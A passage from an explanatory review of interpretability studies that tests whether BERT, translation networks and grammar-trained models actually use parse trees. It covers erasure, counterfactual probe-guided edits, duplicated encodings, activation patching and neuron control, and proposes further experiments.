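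Phrase boundaries are the opposite case. A linear probe found them with 83 to 85% accuracy, compared with about 59% for guessing, but erasing them did no harm when the words were visible. The probe clearly found something that the network didn't need at that point. However, BERT hardly needs grammar to reproduce a visible word. When the word was hidden, erasing phrase ends lowered accuracy by 1.5 points, compared with 0.4 for erasing random directions, so the boundaries may matter a little. Elazar and colleagues erased them just before the final prediction, and suggest that earlier layers may already have used them.

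This caution also applies to the grammar-trained networks. Phrase boundaries are among the features that linear probes recover best from these networks, but high probe accuracy doesn't show that the networks need those boundaries.

### Replacing one parse with another

Erasing a property shows whether it matters, but not whether the network uses it in the way grammar requires. *What if This Modified That?* (Tucker, Qian and Levy, 2021) therefore changes the parse instead. It uses sentences with two correct trees, such as "The woman saw the boy and the dog ___ falling". The missing word should be "were" if the woman saw both the boy and the dog, and "was" if "the dog" starts a new clause.

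They began with BERT's hidden states and a probe trained to predict distances in the tree. Then they adjusted the states, not the probe, until the probe's output matched one of the two trees. Each step was

$$z'\leftarrow z'-\eta\,\nabla_{z'}L\big(f(z'),s'\big)$$

where $z'$ is the edited state, $f$ is the probe, $s'$ the desired tree, $L$ the probe's error and $\eta$ a small step size. Finally, they passed the edited states through the remaining layers. If BERT uses the same information as the probe, the tree with both animals in one phrase should make "were" more likely. Ambiguous sentences are a sensible choice here because both trees are possible, so the edit doesn't force a wrong parse on the network.

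The test set had 243 sentences of this type and 60 like "When the dog scratched the vet ___ ran", where the missing word could be "she" or "immediately". On the standard BERT, edits made with a three-layer distance probe changed the predictions in the expected direction, but edits made with a depth probe didn't. Probes could read trees well from a BERT fine-tuned to answer questions, such as who had the telescope in "The girl saw the boy with the telescope", but the edits didn't change its predictions in the expected direction.

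A follow-up study, *When Does Syntax Mediate Neural Language Model Performance?* (Tucker, Eisape and colleagues, 2022), suggests that the missing effect was partly due to a flaw in the method. A hidden state may store the same information twice. If the probe reads one copy and the later layers read the other, changing the probe's copy doesn't affect the output, so the network appears not to use syntax even though it does.

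They found signs of such duplication in the fourth layer of BERT. According to their estimates, the first half of each hidden state contained 2.2 nats (a nat is about 1.44 bits) of information about a word's depth in the tree, and the second half contained 2.6. The whole state contained only 2.7, less than the sum of 4.8, so the two halves must largely repeat each other.

Tucker and colleagues solved this by hiding a random part of the hidden state at every step of the probe's training, so that the probe had to learn to use all the copies. With 40% hidden, edits made with the depth probe also changed BERT's predictions. They found effects in some fine-tuned models too, and improved a question-answering model's performance by adding information about the correct parse.

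This is the best evidence described here that a language model uses something like a parse tree. But the probes had two hidden layers of 1,024 units each, and probes of about that size easily memorised random labels in Hewitt and Liang's experiment. The successful edits therefore don't show that BERT uses a *linear* encoding of the tree. They may also have changed something related to the tree, such as whether the subject is plural, instead of the tree itself.

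The duplication also affects erasure. Elazar and colleagues had to remove one copy after another, which helps explain why they erased hundreds of directions and why the damage was so hard to interpret.

### Swapping the subject

More recent models allow similar experiments, not necessarily involving trees. In *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations*, Zhang and McCoy (2026) studied prompts such as "the actor will see the student. the student will be seen by the ___". They took a hidden state from the same prompt with "linguist" in place of "actor" and inserted it at the corresponding place in the original prompt. This technique, called activation patching, pushes the model's answer towards "linguist" when applied at the right layer and position.

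They wanted to find out whether a simple formula could predict the patch. In their theory, a hidden state is a sum of products, each of which combines a word's vector $f_i$ with a vector $r_i$ for the role the word plays:

$$h=\sum_i f_i\otimes r_i$$

Changing the subject should then replace only the product that contains the subject role. Patches built this way had nearly the same effects as real ones, with correlations above 0.999, in three language models with 8 to 20 billion parameters.

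The experiment shows that later layers use the information about who did what. But every sentence followed the pattern "the … will … the …", with the subject in second place and the object last, so the role vector could just as easily encode a word's position as its grammatical role. The patches also changed only which word filled a role, not the sentence's structure, so they don't test whether the models use a parse tree. Zhang and McCoy leave syntax trees to future work.

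### Interventions on translation and grammar-trained networks

The most direct experiment on translation models concerns single neurons, each of which contributes one number to a hidden state. In *Identifying and Controlling Important Neurons in Neural Machine Translation*, Bau, Belinkov and colleagues (2018) looked for important neurons without using annotations. They assumed that separately trained models learn similar properties, so a neuron with counterparts in other models is probably important. They found that translation quality depends on these neurons and that many of them reflect common linguistic phenomena. They could also alter the translations in predictable ways by changing the activity of individual neurons.

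So at least some of the linguistic information in a translation network affects its translations. This fits with Shi and colleagues' finding that ten units were almost enough to identify tense or voice. But no single number can describe how all the words in a sentence fit together, as a parse tree does. The experiment by Bau and colleagues therefore supports the claim that the network uses individual properties, but not that it uses trees.

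Removing attention heads, as Voita and colleagues did, is also a kind of intervention. The syntactic heads survived, which suggests that translation benefits from them. But the network continued to train while it was losing heads, so the result doesn't show exactly what the original network used.

None of the translation experiments described here edits a parse and then checks the translation. Translation would suit such a test because the output can reveal which tree the network used. "Old men and women", for example, has two trees. If both groups are old, the French is "les hommes et les femmes âgés", and if only the men are, it is "les hommes âgés et les femmes". An experimenter could change the encoder's states until a linear probe decoded the other tree, then check whether "âgés" changed position. The states may hold duplicate copies of the tree, so the probe should have learned to use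 all of the hidden state.

The cfg3f experiments described above don't include edits to hidden states either, so they don't show whether the network relies on the labels it stores.

Editing the network's representations could test whether it uses a label that a probe finds. In the toy grammar from earlier, each string consists of an A (1 2) and a B (1 1) in either order, so the symbol after "1 2 1" has to be 1. Suppose an experimenter changes the label stored at position 2 from A to B. If the network relies on that label, it should now predict 2, as if an A still had to follow.

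If the prediction stayed the same, the network might have worked out the label again from the symbols, which is easy in such a short string. In cfg3f, a phrase near the top of the tree can be a hundred symbols long, so working out its label again would take much more computation. Changing one of those labels would therefore be a more demanding test. A successful edit should change both the symbols the network predicts next and the labels a probe finds for the larger phrases around the edited one.
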